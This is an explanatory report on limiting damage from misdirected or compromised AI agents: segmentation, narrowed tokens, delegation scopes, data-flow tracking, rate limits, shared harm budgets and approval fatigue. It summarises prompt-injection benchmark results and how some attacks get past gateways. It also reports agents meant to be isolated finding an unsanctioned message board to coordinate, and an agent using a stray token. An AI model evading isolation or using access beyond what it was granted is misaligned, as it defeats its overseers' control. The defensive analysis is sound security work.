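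There is little sign so far of such an outbreak among companies' working agents. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a hidden instruction reached many agents and later set off destruction, though a simpler outbreak could have occurred. Parts of this scenario have appeared outside experiments on spread. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites an OpenAI report that self-copying prompt injections emerged while the company was training its models against attacks, with no effect outside simulated tools. It also cites a count of 506 posts containing prompt injections within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Agents could have read those posts, but the count doesn't show whether the injections affected them.

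The nearest recorded case may be the Hugging Face attack. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, the 700 OpenAI agents involved came from a group of roughly 1,200. The agents in this group were meant to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate through an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They used the board to coordinate, so shared content clearly played a part. To calculate R, investigators would also need to know how many of the 700 joined because of something they read there.

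## How much do segmentation and narrower permissions contain?

Segmentation divides systems or data into zones so that access to one does not give access to the rest. How well it works depends on how few channels between the zones remain open. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in the Hugging Face attack from one another, but the agents found a channel that was still open. On a network, the zones are groups of machines, while in a shared workspace they are sets of records separated by permissions. Most measurements of segmentation so far come from networks.

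### Barriers inside a network

A conventional firewall separates an organisation's network from the internet. A machine behind it can often contact almost any other, which helped NotPetya spread through Maersk in minutes. Microsegmentation puts a barrier around each small group of machines, such as the ones that run the payroll application. The barrier blocks every connection that is not on a list, a policy called deny by default. Each entry names a source, a destination and a service. The payroll web server might be allowed to query the payroll database, while a sales department laptop could not contact that database.

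*Microsegmentation in Zero Trust Part One* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), assumes that intruders will get in somewhere and aims to limit what they can reach from there. It describes four phases, in which staff choose which resources to segment, identify what each depends on, write the policies and deploy them. If staff overlook a dependency, the new policies may break an application.

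Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, calculated the effect on two real networks, one at a university and one at a life-care organisation. They compared each network's segmentation rules with a flat network in which every machine could contact every other:

| | University, flat | University, segmented | Life-care organisation, flat | Life-care organisation, segmented |
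|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines** | 300 | 300 | 238 | 238 |
| **Direct connections allowed** | 90,000 | 4,045 | 56,644 | 3,007 |
| **Connections possible directly or through other machines** | 90,000 | 84,970 | 56,644 | 41,179 |
| **Average steps between connected machines** | 1 | 2.14 | 1 | 2.17 |

Segmentation cut direct connections by about 95 per cent at both the university and the life-care organisation. But for an intruder who could take over each machine along the way, it removed only 5.6 per cent of the possible connections at the university and 27.3 per cent at the life-care organisation. Most of the remaining routes ran through management services that nearly every machine has to contact, such as the account directory and the backup system. The university had more of these services, so segmentation cut off less there.

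Basta and colleagues assumed a flat network and did not measure which connections had worked before segmentation, but their assumption may be close to normal. Zero Networks' *2026 Lateral Movement Exposure Report* (2026) found that, across 312 company networks, one compromised machine could directly contact a median of 85 per cent of internal systems. Zero Networks sells segmentation, so it benefits from a high figure, and a machine that can contact a system cannot necessarily control it.

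For the university, Basta and colleagues also used a vulnerability scan to identify which routes an intruder could exploit. Segmentation reduced the number of shortest attack paths from 1,633,440 to 3,455. The very shortest still took two steps, and 265 of the 359 two-step paths remained. Their results table shows that the average path lengthened from 5 steps to 10, but their counts of paths by length imply that it shortened, so segmentation seems to have removed mostly the long paths.

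They also estimated how likely an intruder was to compromise each machine. That likelihood fell by only 20 per cent on average, because the machines still had the same software flaws. This figure is closer to what an organisation wants to know than the 99.7 per cent fall in paths, though it comes from a model, not observed attacks. One of the four researchers worked for ditno, a segmentation vendor.

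*Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network* (Ankrah, 2026) compared a flat Windows network with two segmented versions in a laboratory. The first allowed only the connections that applications depended on. The second also restricted administrators' routes by identity and role, the kind of routes that stayed open at the university. Ankrah found that segmentation materially reduced an attacker's reach inside the network and sped up containment, with a manageable effect on performance. A laboratory network has fewer forgotten dependencies than a real one, so the performance result in particular may be optimistic.

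The commercial evidence is weaker. In 2020 the security firm Bishop Fox tested segmentation for Illumio, which sells it. Bishop Fox reported in *Micro Segmentation Extends Timeline and Difficulty to Attack* that segmentation made the target 300 to 950 per cent harder for intruders to reach. Basta and colleagues object that the measure reflects the testers' skill and that the network was simulated.

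Akamai's *Segmentation Impact Study* (2025) surveyed 1,200 security and technology leaders. More than 90 per cent of their organisations had some form of segmentation, but only 35 per cent had microsegmentation. Organisations with microsegmentation contained ransomware 21.4 per cent faster on average, or 32.6 per cent faster at companies with revenue above $1 billion. Akamai sells microsegmentation, and the leaders were reporting on their own organisations. Organisations with a dedicated security operations centre were also more likely to microsegment their applications (46 per cent, against 31 per cent of the others), and such a centre would speed up containment by itself. Even at face value, a 21.4 per cent improvement would only cut ten hours to just under eight, which is too slow to stop copying like that at Cloudflare, which took about three minutes.

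### Why a valid token passes through

Suppose the support agent runs on a server inside a well-segmented network. It needs the mail service, the customer records and the file store, so all three are on the server's list of permitted connections. The firewalls that Basta and colleagues studied check addresses, ports and protocols, but not the content of a request. To these firewalls, reading one case file looks much like reading 40,000, because both are permitted connections from the same server to the same service. The agent can also go from mail to customer records without passing through another machine, since it holds a valid token for each.

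An intruder with a stolen token may bypass the internal network. The Salesloft intruder used Drift's tokens to access Salesforce directly, so barriers between Cloudflare's machines could not have stopped the copying of data.

CISA's guidance recognises the problem and extends microsegmentation beyond the network. Enforcement points can sit in an application or database, base decisions on the requester's identity and circumstances, and repeat the check while the connection is in use. For an agent, the enforcement point has to interpret requests in enough detail to distinguish one client's file from another's.

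Network barriers still help in a few cases. If an agent can contact only a short list of outside servers, an intruder has fewer ways to get data out or send the agent new instructions. The list gives little protection if it includes a mail service that delivers to any address.

### Zones and tokens in the workspace

An organisation can divide a workspace by client, project or department. Suppose it splits the 40,000 case files into 200 client zones of 200 files each, and gives the support agent a token for only one zone at a time. A complaint that misdirects the agent then exposes 200 files, or 0.5 per cent of the total. But if the injected text stays in the agent's memory and the agent works for 30 clients that day, the attack could reach 6,000 files. The organisation therefore also needs to start the agent afresh for each client, or at least give it a separate memory for each.

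Shared services can undo segmentation, as they did at the university. An agent can get around the barriers through a search tool that indexes every zone or a service account that has access to all of them. The internal tool at WorkOS was such a service. A template that agents in all zones can edit also connects the zones, though it passes text between them without granting access.

Separate identities make the zones enforceable. If each agent has its own identity, an administrator can remove its access to one zone without affecting the others. A separate token for each task limits access further, since the token can expire when the task ends.

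Short-lived tokens mainly help when a token is stolen. The Salesforce thefts through Drift lasted at least ten days, and tokens that expired after an hour would have forced the intruder to keep obtaining new ones. But the main theft at Cloudflare took only about three minutes, so an intruder could complete one like it before a one-hour token expired. Expiry helps even less against a misdirected agent, which can get its next token through the normal process.

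A token's permissions therefore matter more than its lifetime. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026) describes several ways to fit a token to a task. In one, a system compares the task's description with the available permissions and issues a token with only the closest matches. A language model may make that comparison, and it can choose the wrong permissions.

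Another design uses macaroons, which are tokens that any holder can restrict further. An agent could add "client 17 only" before passing its macaroon to a sub-agent. A new cryptographic signature covers the restriction, so the sub-agent cannot remove it. This prevents permissions from growing as agents pass them on, but it can't correct a token that was too broad at the start.

In some systems, an intermediary holds the credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf, so the agent never receives a reusable one. In one version, the user approves a precise description of an operation, and the intermediary carries out only the operation that matches it. If PocketOS had kept its Railway token with such an intermediary, the agent would have found no usable token in the file it opened.

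Restrictions can also get lost between the policy and the token. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to one person, Alice. The policy records both limits, but the system then issues a token that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the token correctly and would deliver any document to anyone. Zhou and Zhang state the general requirement as a subset relation:

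effects that the tokens and checks allow ⊆ effects that the approved policy permits

The Railway token at PocketOS failed this test.

A token that grants only the permissions an agent's plan needs may still be broader than necessary if the plan is a bad one. Suppose an agent can write a report either by processing a few approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, so removing unused ones would not narrow the agent's access. Zhou and Zhang recommend that agents first look for a plan that works within their existing permissions, and ask for more only if they find none.

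### Separate agents for reading and acting

Much of the danger comes from one agent both reading text from strangers and having powerful tools. An organisation that handles customer complaints can split the work between two agents. The first reads each complaint and can only fill in a form with fields such as order number and problem type. The second can look up orders and issue refunds but sees only the form.

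An injection in the complaint can still make the first agent put the wrong order number on the form, but it can't easily make the second agent export the customer list, because the form has no field for such a request. Adding a free-text "summary" field would bring back that risk, because the second agent would then read text the stranger had influenced.

Even a narrow answer can do harm if too much depends on it. Zhou and Zhang describe a workflow that asks a source whether a draft has approval for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A false "yes" is enough to send a confidential document out of the company, so the system also has to check that the source has the authority to approve the release.

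Old case files can also contain text written by strangers, so the second agent shouldn't read them freely either. In a support department, this restriction excludes much of the useful background.

### Permissions that narrow with each delegation

*Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, sets out rules for agents that pass work to other agents. A gateway outside the model holds the permissions for each session and checks every tool call. Each agent has a scope with four parts, S = (R, A, D, X):

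- R is the set of resources it may use.
- A is the set of action types it may take, such as reading or sending outside the company.
- D is the set of data classes it may handle, such as public or confidential.
- X is the set of pairs of action types that it may not combine in one session.

The fourth part covers harm that comes from combining permissions. An agent may need to read confidential files for one task and send outside email for another, but with both permissions it could leak the files. If X contains the pair "read" and "send outside", the gateway blocks the second action once the agent has taken the first.

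When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and all the prohibitions from either. Suppose a support agent delegates the drafting of a reply:

| | Support agent | Drafting role | Drafting agent's scope |
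|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources** | Case files, help articles, invoices | Case files, help articles, style guide | Case files, help articles |
| **Actions** | Read, write, send outside | Read, write, delete | Read, write |
| **Data classes** | Public, internal, confidential | Public, internal | Public, internal |
| **Forbidden pairs** | Read + send outside | Read + delete | Both pairs |

The gateway also limits each agent to resources whose scores fit within its remaining blast-radius budget. A resource's score, from 0 to 1, depends on how far harm to it would spread, how hard that harm would be to reverse and how sensitive the data is, with default weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With these weights, Muruaga gives a calendar entry 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72, an outside email 0.78 and a production database 0.88.

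By default, the ceiling falls by 30 per cent at each delegation. If a user's session starts with a ceiling of 1.2, the first agent's ceiling is 0.84 and its sub-agent's is about 0.59. The first agent could open a customer's record but not the production database. If it first uses a shared document, which takes up 0.40, it has 0.44 left and can no longer open the customer's record. The same 0.40 counts against the sub-agent's ceiling, which leaves it about 0.19, enough for one calendar entry.

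Those numbers would be far too strict for a support team, because the first agent could open only one customer record per session. Each organisation would have to set scores and ceilings to suit its own work. The weighted average can also hide a high score on one factor. An outside email, for example, gets the maximum for irreversibility but only 0.78 overall. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by using the highest score.

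Muruaga proves that an agent's maximum blast radius can never be larger than that of the agent that delegated to it. For agent p, it is:

BR(p) = R(p) ∩ {r : score(r) ≤ ceiling(p) − spent(p)}

Delegation can't add a resource to R(p), because the new set is an intersection with the old one. It also can't raise the ceiling or reduce the recorded spending, so the unspent budget can't grow, and any resource that fits the new budget would also have fitted the old one. Each of the new agent's two sets is therefore a subset of the earlier agent's corresponding set, so the overlap between them is a subset of the earlier overlap. The same reasoning applies to every further delegation.

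The inherited spending is essential because, without it, a sub-agent in the example would have 0.59 available, more than the 0.44 left to the agent above it.

The theorem doesn't limit the first agent's reach, so a whole chain of agents could have access to far too much. It also compares each agent only with the one above it, so two sub-agents working side by side could each stay within 0.19 and together spend twice that, unless they draw on a shared balance. Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with an agent that has permission to buy one item and delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one. They solve it by checking and reserving the remaining allowance in a single step, so that two agents can't claim it at once.

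### How well the limits worked in tests

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while attackers try to misdirect them. He did not rely on the model being fooled. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test software inserted the attacker's call itself, as if the model had obeyed completely. He used a second benchmark, InjecAgent, to check which attacks the rules would block:

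| Type of attack | Success without the limits | Success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft, AgentDojo | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Data theft, InjecAgent | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent | 100% | 60.4% |

Forbidding certain combinations of actions stopped most of the data theft, because stealing data usually takes at least two actions. The lower figures for destruction and manipulation came from a separate check that compares each action with the purpose the user declared at the start. That check worked less well when the attack resembled the task. In the office domain, 30 per cent of the manipulation attacks still succeeded, all by creating calendar entries during tasks that also involved writing.

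Most of the direct-harm attacks in InjecAgent got through because they needed only one permitted action with harmful details. The system can block all payments by an agent, but it does not check whether a payment is going to the right account.

The limits also blocked some legitimate work. Across 949 combinations of a task and an attack, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve those actions. In the office domain, completion fell from 96.2 per cent to 81.5 per cent without the simulated approver and 86.7 per cent with it. Checking an action took less than a millisecond.

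These results are strong evidence that the gateway enforces its rules even when the model is completely compromised, but weaker evidence that an organisation would write the right rules. Muruaga prepared separate rules for each AgentDojo domain, with three to seven forbidden pairs and two to eight longer sequences, and the attacks in a public benchmark are known in advance. In a direct comparison, an existing system called Progent also reduced successful attacks to zero in the domains it covered, and its users' tasks succeeded 1.6 percentage points more often than with the gateway.

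### Where the guarantee stops

A second theorem in *Bounded Agents* covers forbidden combinations of actions. Suppose every prohibited outcome requires some pair of actions, and X, the set of forbidden pairs, contains at least one such pair for each outcome. Then no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes, because the gateway records the first action in a pair and refuses the second. The gateway must process actions one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could each take half of a forbidden pair before either action was recorded.

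The result depends on the list being complete. Removing one pair from X raised data theft on InjecAgent from 0 to 39.9 per cent. Four of the 18 attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo deleted files, because the list did not forbid deleting after reading. The tools must also be labelled correctly. On a third benchmark, 60 of 400 attacks succeeded because two tools that export data were labelled "write" instead of "send outside".

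The harder problem for the support agent is that its job requires a forbidden combination of actions, reading case files and then writing to customers, who are outside the company. Muruaga's system can lift the prohibition on a pair of actions when the declared task needs both, but the theorem then no longer rules out data theft through that pair. Zones would limit which files could leave. Checking the recipient could limit where they go, but the system's design doesn't include that check.

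The theorem also assumes that every action goes through the gateway and that nobody has compromised the gateway. An agent that finds a stray token, like the one at PocketOS, can use it to bypass the gateway unless the service accepts calls only from the gateway.

Muruaga's basic threat model has one compromised party, such as an agent or tool. Additional compromised parties weaken the guarantees less than might be expected, because the gateway holds the scopes and budgets and every agent still has to obey them. Compromised agents gain more by working in separate sessions, because the record of past actions covers only one session. One agent can read a confidential file and save its contents in a shared document, and another can send the document out the next day. Muruaga designed 24 attack variants against his own system, and the only one that got through split reading and sending in this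 way.

This gap is serious in a shared workspace, where compromises can spread through documents like these. A record that followed the data from session to session would help, but Muruaga leaves it to future work.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, controls how data moves rather than which actions an agent can combine. A planning model sees the user's request, but none of the text that tools return, and writes a short program for the whole task. A separate model without tools extracts information from outside text. An interpreter runs the program, records where every value came from, and checks those origins against a policy before each tool call.

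Suppose an employee asks for a customer to be sent the status of their order. The program reads the customer's complaint, extracts the order number, looks up the order and sends the result to the address in the customer's record. An instruction in the complaint to forward all case files to a stranger has no effect, because the planner has already written the program without a forwarding step. If the complaint gives a false order number, the program will use it. But the interpreter records that the number came from the complaint, so a policy could block sending one customer's order details to another.

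This suits the support agent better than a ban on reading and then sending, because the policy can allow each customer's data to go to that customer alone. It works less well when the right steps depend on what the agent reads. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents, notes that the planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool. They consider this a modest, one-time job, which seems fair for an order system. But an email asking the company to "deal with the points in the attached letter" has no such format, and a plan written beforehand can't include the steps those points will require.

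CaMeL's protection is very good in tests. *CapLite* (2026) reports that only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded against it. The estimates of its cost vary with the task and the way of measuring it:

- *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as without a defence, both measured in the fragments that models process.
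- *CapLite* found an average of 93,700 fragments per task across 15 models, against 28,000 without a defence, or about 3.3 times as many.
- *AttriGuard* (2026) found that tasks took roughly 10 to 100 times as long.
- *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer's screen. On 17 tasks, input rose by 64 per cent, but output was 35 times as large. The whole test cost $5.40, or about 32 cents a task.

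An extra 32 cents would be trivial for a contract review and probably too much for a routine password question. A customer waiting for an answer may mind the delay more. Prices for a given level of performance have been falling quickly, so the delay is likely to become the bigger objection. Several of these sources come from people proposing competing defences, who have a reason to make CaMeL look expensive. *CapLite*, for instance, reports no successful attacks against its own design at less than a fifth of CaMeL's cost. But its figures also imply that, on the small models CapLite was built for, both designs completed fewer than a third of tasks while under attack.

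The two approaches leave different gaps:

| | *Bounded Agents* | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| **What it checks** | The type of action, the resource and the agent's earlier actions | Where each value came from and where it is going |
| **What injected text can still do** | Choose any permitted action that fits the task | Supply false values, but not add steps |
| **Main weakness** | Harmful details in a single action; attacks over several sessions | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
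| **What staff must prepare** | Scopes, action labels and forbidden combinations | Output formats and rules for data |
| **Main cost** | Some legitimate tasks fail | More computing and longer waits |

An organisation could combine a data policy, a gateway and separate customer zones. The policy would determine which customer may receive a case file, the gateway would limit what the agent does with the file, and the agent's token would open only that customer's zone.

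### The state of access control for agents

Zhou and Zhang sort current research into four groups: writing policies, identifying agents and delegating permissions to them, checking actions, and controlling the flow of data. Each group has working prototypes, but much less is known about how well the approaches work together. A restriction can disappear whenever one system hands a task to another, as with the mail token that no longer mentioned Alice.

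One proposal is to give every tool a description of its possible effects, including which data it sends and to whom. A gateway could then use the description to check each call against the policy before allowing it. The descriptions would need constant upkeep, because a supplier can change a tool to forward data to another company without changing the tool's name or inputs.

Zhou and Zhang also propose that tests count the unauthorised effects that remain possible, as well as the ones that occur. An agent might finish every task in a benchmark without misusing anything while holding a token for all 40,000 case files. A test that measured only whether attacks succeeded would record no harm, but their measure would count the unused access, because a different injection could expose every file.

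## How far do rate limits and approval steps bound the damage?

If an agent holds a token for all 40,000 case files, a rate limit can increase the time it needs to read them. An approval step makes an action wait until someone other than the agent agrees to it. Neither changes what the agent can reach. A rate limit's value depends on how much harm the agent can do within it, and an approval step's value depends on whether the person approving notices that something is wrong.

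### The token-bucket limit

A common kind of rate limit is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits to act and have nothing to do with credentials. The bucket holds up to b permits, and each action uses one. The system adds r permits a minute until the bucket is full, and an agent that has used them all has to wait. In T minutes, the agent can use at most the b permits it started with and the rT that arrive:

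actions in time T ≤ b + rT

Suppose the file store allows the support agent a burst of b = 100 records and a refill of r = 60 a minute. The last column adds a rolling cap of 2,000 records in any 24 hours:

| Time until someone stops the agent | Most records read, token bucket alone | Most records read, with the daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 280 | 280 |
| 30 minutes | 1,900 | 1,900 |
| 1 day | 86,500 | 2,000 |
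| 5 days | 432,100 | 10,000 |

The bucket tightly limits reading over half an hour, but the agent could still read all 40,000 files in about 11 hours. With the daily cap, reading every file would take just over 19 days. Five days is a realistic delay, since the researcher's agent first entered the WorkOS tool, which had no rate limit, five days before the bulk copying.

The cap has to apply over a rolling 24-hour period. If it reset at midnight, an agent that started half an hour earlier could read about 4,000 records in little more than an hour. The cap has no effect in the first 32 minutes, so the loss in a shorter incident depends entirely on b and r.

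### Slowing worms

Much of the research on rate limits concerns worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. Around 2002, worms were spreading far faster than people could respond. *Throttling Viruses* (Williamson, 2002) observed that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, while a healthy one makes fewer connections, often to machines it has contacted recently, and so proposed limiting only connections to new machines.

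In *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, Twycross and Williamson (2003) describe a rate limiter they built at Hewlett-Packard. The throttle keeps a list of five recently contacted machines and lets connections to them through immediately. Requests to contact any other machine may have to join a queue, and the throttle releases one destination from the queue each second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections.

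The throttle stopped a real worm, Nimda, in a quarter of a second, after it had made one connection. A test worm that tried 20 machines a second took 5.44 seconds to stop and made five connections. The throttle releases one queued request each second and stops a worm when the queue fills, so slower worms run for longer. A worm that tried two new machines a second would run for about 100 seconds. A worm that tried only one a second would never fill the queue, and could contact 86,400 machines a day.

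Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on a network of 16 machines:

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic, compared with no throttles |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
| 25% | All 16 in a similar time | About 75% |
| 50% | All 16 in a similar time | Less than half |
| 75% | About half the machines in that time, and not all after 70 minutes | About 10% |
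| All | None | Quickly fell to zero |

The throttle doesn't stop a worm from entering a machine, only from leaving it, so Nimda could still spread from the unprotected machines, and protecting up to half of the network did little to slow it. An organisation can avoid this problem by enforcing the limit in the mail server or file store that all its agents share.

The throttle had little effect on normal traffic in preliminary tests by HP, which developed it. Researchers who installed it reported no slowdown. In a simulation using recorded traffic from HP's internal network, most normal connections went through without delay, and the throttle mistook none for a worm's. *Empirical Analysis of Rate Limiting Mechanisms* (Wong, Bielski and colleagues, 2005) compared several schemes on real traffic and attack records from a sizable network. Schemes based on DNS, the system that translates machines'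 names into numeric addresses, made substantially fewer errors than those based on other traffic statistics. Ordinary programs usually look up a name before connecting, whereas a worm that guesses addresses does not.

Throttling also seems to suit chat. *Virus throttling for instant messaging* studied how malicious software would spread through people's real contact lists. It found that throttling would greatly reduce the software's effects, and that the messaging server could apply it fairly easily.

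Limits on new or unusual destinations disrupt ordinary work less than limits on all activity, because ordinary work mostly returns to familiar destinations. An organisation could let an agent write freely to established correspondents but to only ten new outside addresses an hour. A support agent hears from strangers all day, so the rule would have to exempt replies to people who wrote first, and an attacker can qualify for that exemption by writing first. The organisation would also still need a limit on volume, because one new address is enough to receive all 40,000 files.

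### The cost to bulk work

In April 2024 Microsoft proposed an additional limit of 2,000 external recipients in any 24 hours for each Exchange Online mailbox, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026). Each mailbox could already send to 10,000 recipients in 24 hours, according to the University of Toronto's *Exchange Online Introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2025). Microsoft postponed the new limit after customers objected, then cancelled it indefinitely in January 2026. Customers had said it would create "significant operational challenges", according to heise online's *Microsoft cancels spam protection measure in Exchange Online*.

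Under that limit, a business sending 5,000 invoices from one mailbox at the end of the month would have needed more than two days. A limit on new recipients would not have delayed invoices to existing customers, but it would have delayed a first mailing to a new list. An organisation limiting its own agents has an easier task than Microsoft, which had to choose one number for everybody. It can give the invoicing job a separate identity with a high limit and permission to email only the customers on that month's list.

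### Knight Capital and limits before trades

Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires American stockbrokers to have controls designed to stop an order from reaching the market if it would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also be designed to catch erroneous and duplicate orders.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a broker without adequate controls lost over $460 million. In July 2012, a Knight technician installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the last one, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, customers' orders triggered the old code, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades.

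Knight had a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed $2 million in roughly a second. An automatic stop at that point would have prevented nearly all of the loss.

Staff also had chances to intervene. Knight's systems sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and that lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted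 nor denied the findings.

A limit on the size of each order would have done little, because the orders were small. Knight needed a limit on the total, or a comparison between the orders entering and leaving the system. The equivalent for a support agent would be to compare the number of records it opens with the number of cases it has received.

### Where counting calls fails

The token-bucket formula counts actions, and actions differ enormously in the harm they do. At PocketOS, a single call was enough.

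Bulk operations cause a similar problem. The intruder at Cloudflare used a standard export function, which can return a whole collection of records in a handful of calls, so the limit has to count records, recipients or money rather than calls. *RATION* (2026), a design for risk-based access control, sets one maximum for a single action and another for the total across calls. For example, an employee could authorise refunds of up to $50 each and $500 in total.

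The system also has to check the size of a request before carrying it out. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which sets budgets for the computing an agent uses, notes that how much a call to a language model uses is known only when the call finishes. Such a budget can stop only the calls after the one that exceeds it. A file store can block the request that would exceed its limit by counting the records it would return before returning any.

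Splitting work among identities defeats even a well-chosen limit. If 50 agents each have the allowance in the earlier example, they can together read up to 95,000 records in 30 minutes. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) simulates this problem with purchasing agents. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy, every order passed its own check. With ten agents, the company stayed within its tolerance, but the average loss was 2.4 times the tolerance with 50 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

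The simulation assumes that agents respond similarly to the same event, and some evidence supports this. In recorded runs of the AgentDojo benchmark, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler found that a single planted instruction led to the same external action in 84 per cent of runs on average, even though the agents were doing different tasks.

### Budgets weighted by harm

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose that all of a company's agents draw on one budget, measured in expected harm. Before each action, the system estimates the loss that would remain after refunds and other recovery, and reserves that amount from the budget. If the total would exceed the budget, the system refuses the action or refers it to a person. Cancelling a draft order would use almost none of the budget, while signing a long contract would use a lot of it. The system bases its estimate on a trusted description of the tool,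 so a misdirected agent cannot declare its own actions harmless.

In the simulation, the average order lost 25 per cent of its value, but the system counted 52 per cent against the budget to allow for bad outcomes. A $15,000 order therefore used $7,800 of the $250,000 budget, and 32 such orders used nearly all of it. The company stayed within its tolerance in all 300 runs. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small payments, the individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000.

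A circuit breaker, which halts every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance, did worse. When its information arrived late, losses ended at 2.2 times the tolerance because the agents had completed more purchases by then. Knight's monitoring screen had the same weakness, and it also required a person to act on it.

The shared budget also disrupted the teams' work. It allowed all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14 per cent of the rush that followed, and then blocked routine work until the budget renewed. Letting a person authorise a limited number of extra orders restored 93 per cent of the later work but added $75,000 in exposure. Smaller budgets within the main one also helped by preventing one busy team from using up everyone's allowance.

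The greater difficulty is setting the prices. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 per cent of runs when the system charged half the correct amount, in 77 per cent when attackers passed off non-refundable payments as refundable, and in 59 per cent when the event that triggered the purchases also made them harder to recover. A case file is harder to price than a purchase because it has no obvious dollar value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that companies may need separate budgets for money, data and disruption.

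The budget in *Bounded Agents* also counts more harmful actions more heavily, but it applies to a single chain of delegation, so it would not add up purchases by 50 separate agents.

### Delays and second opinions

Some actions are too serious to allow even once without a check. One remedy is to delay them, as Railway now does with deletions. A mail system could hold an agent's messages to new outside addresses for 15 minutes. Delay interrupts ordinary work less than refusal does, which is why the virus throttle queued connections before it blocked any. But a delay only helps if somebody is likely to notice the problem in time, and it doesn't protect files the agent has already read.

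The other remedy is approval by a second person. At Knight, nobody checked the technician's work, and the SEC concluded that a double-check could have found the missed server. That check would have happened once, before a major change, whereas many agents ask for approval dozens of times a day, and people respond quite differently to requests that frequent.

### Approval fatigue

Users accepted 93 per cent of the permission requests from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company's later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97 per cent. Most requests concern harmless commands, so a high rate does not prove inattention. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

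Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers use the agent for a coding task. Partway through, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, because people who click quickly would reach 50 requests sooner. The testers may also have cared less than they would have about their own projects, and Anthropic was using the results to justify changing its product. Even so, about five in six of the testers who saw the command early in a session approved it, before they had much reason to be tired.

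Many people stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission requests turned off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, in 31 the request had not explained the command's effect, and some involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learns to stop asking because the user always agrees could therefore be learning from approvals the user gave without thinking.

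Better information helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive summary totals only, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is correct, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices. The volunteers saw one of four kinds of request:

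| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

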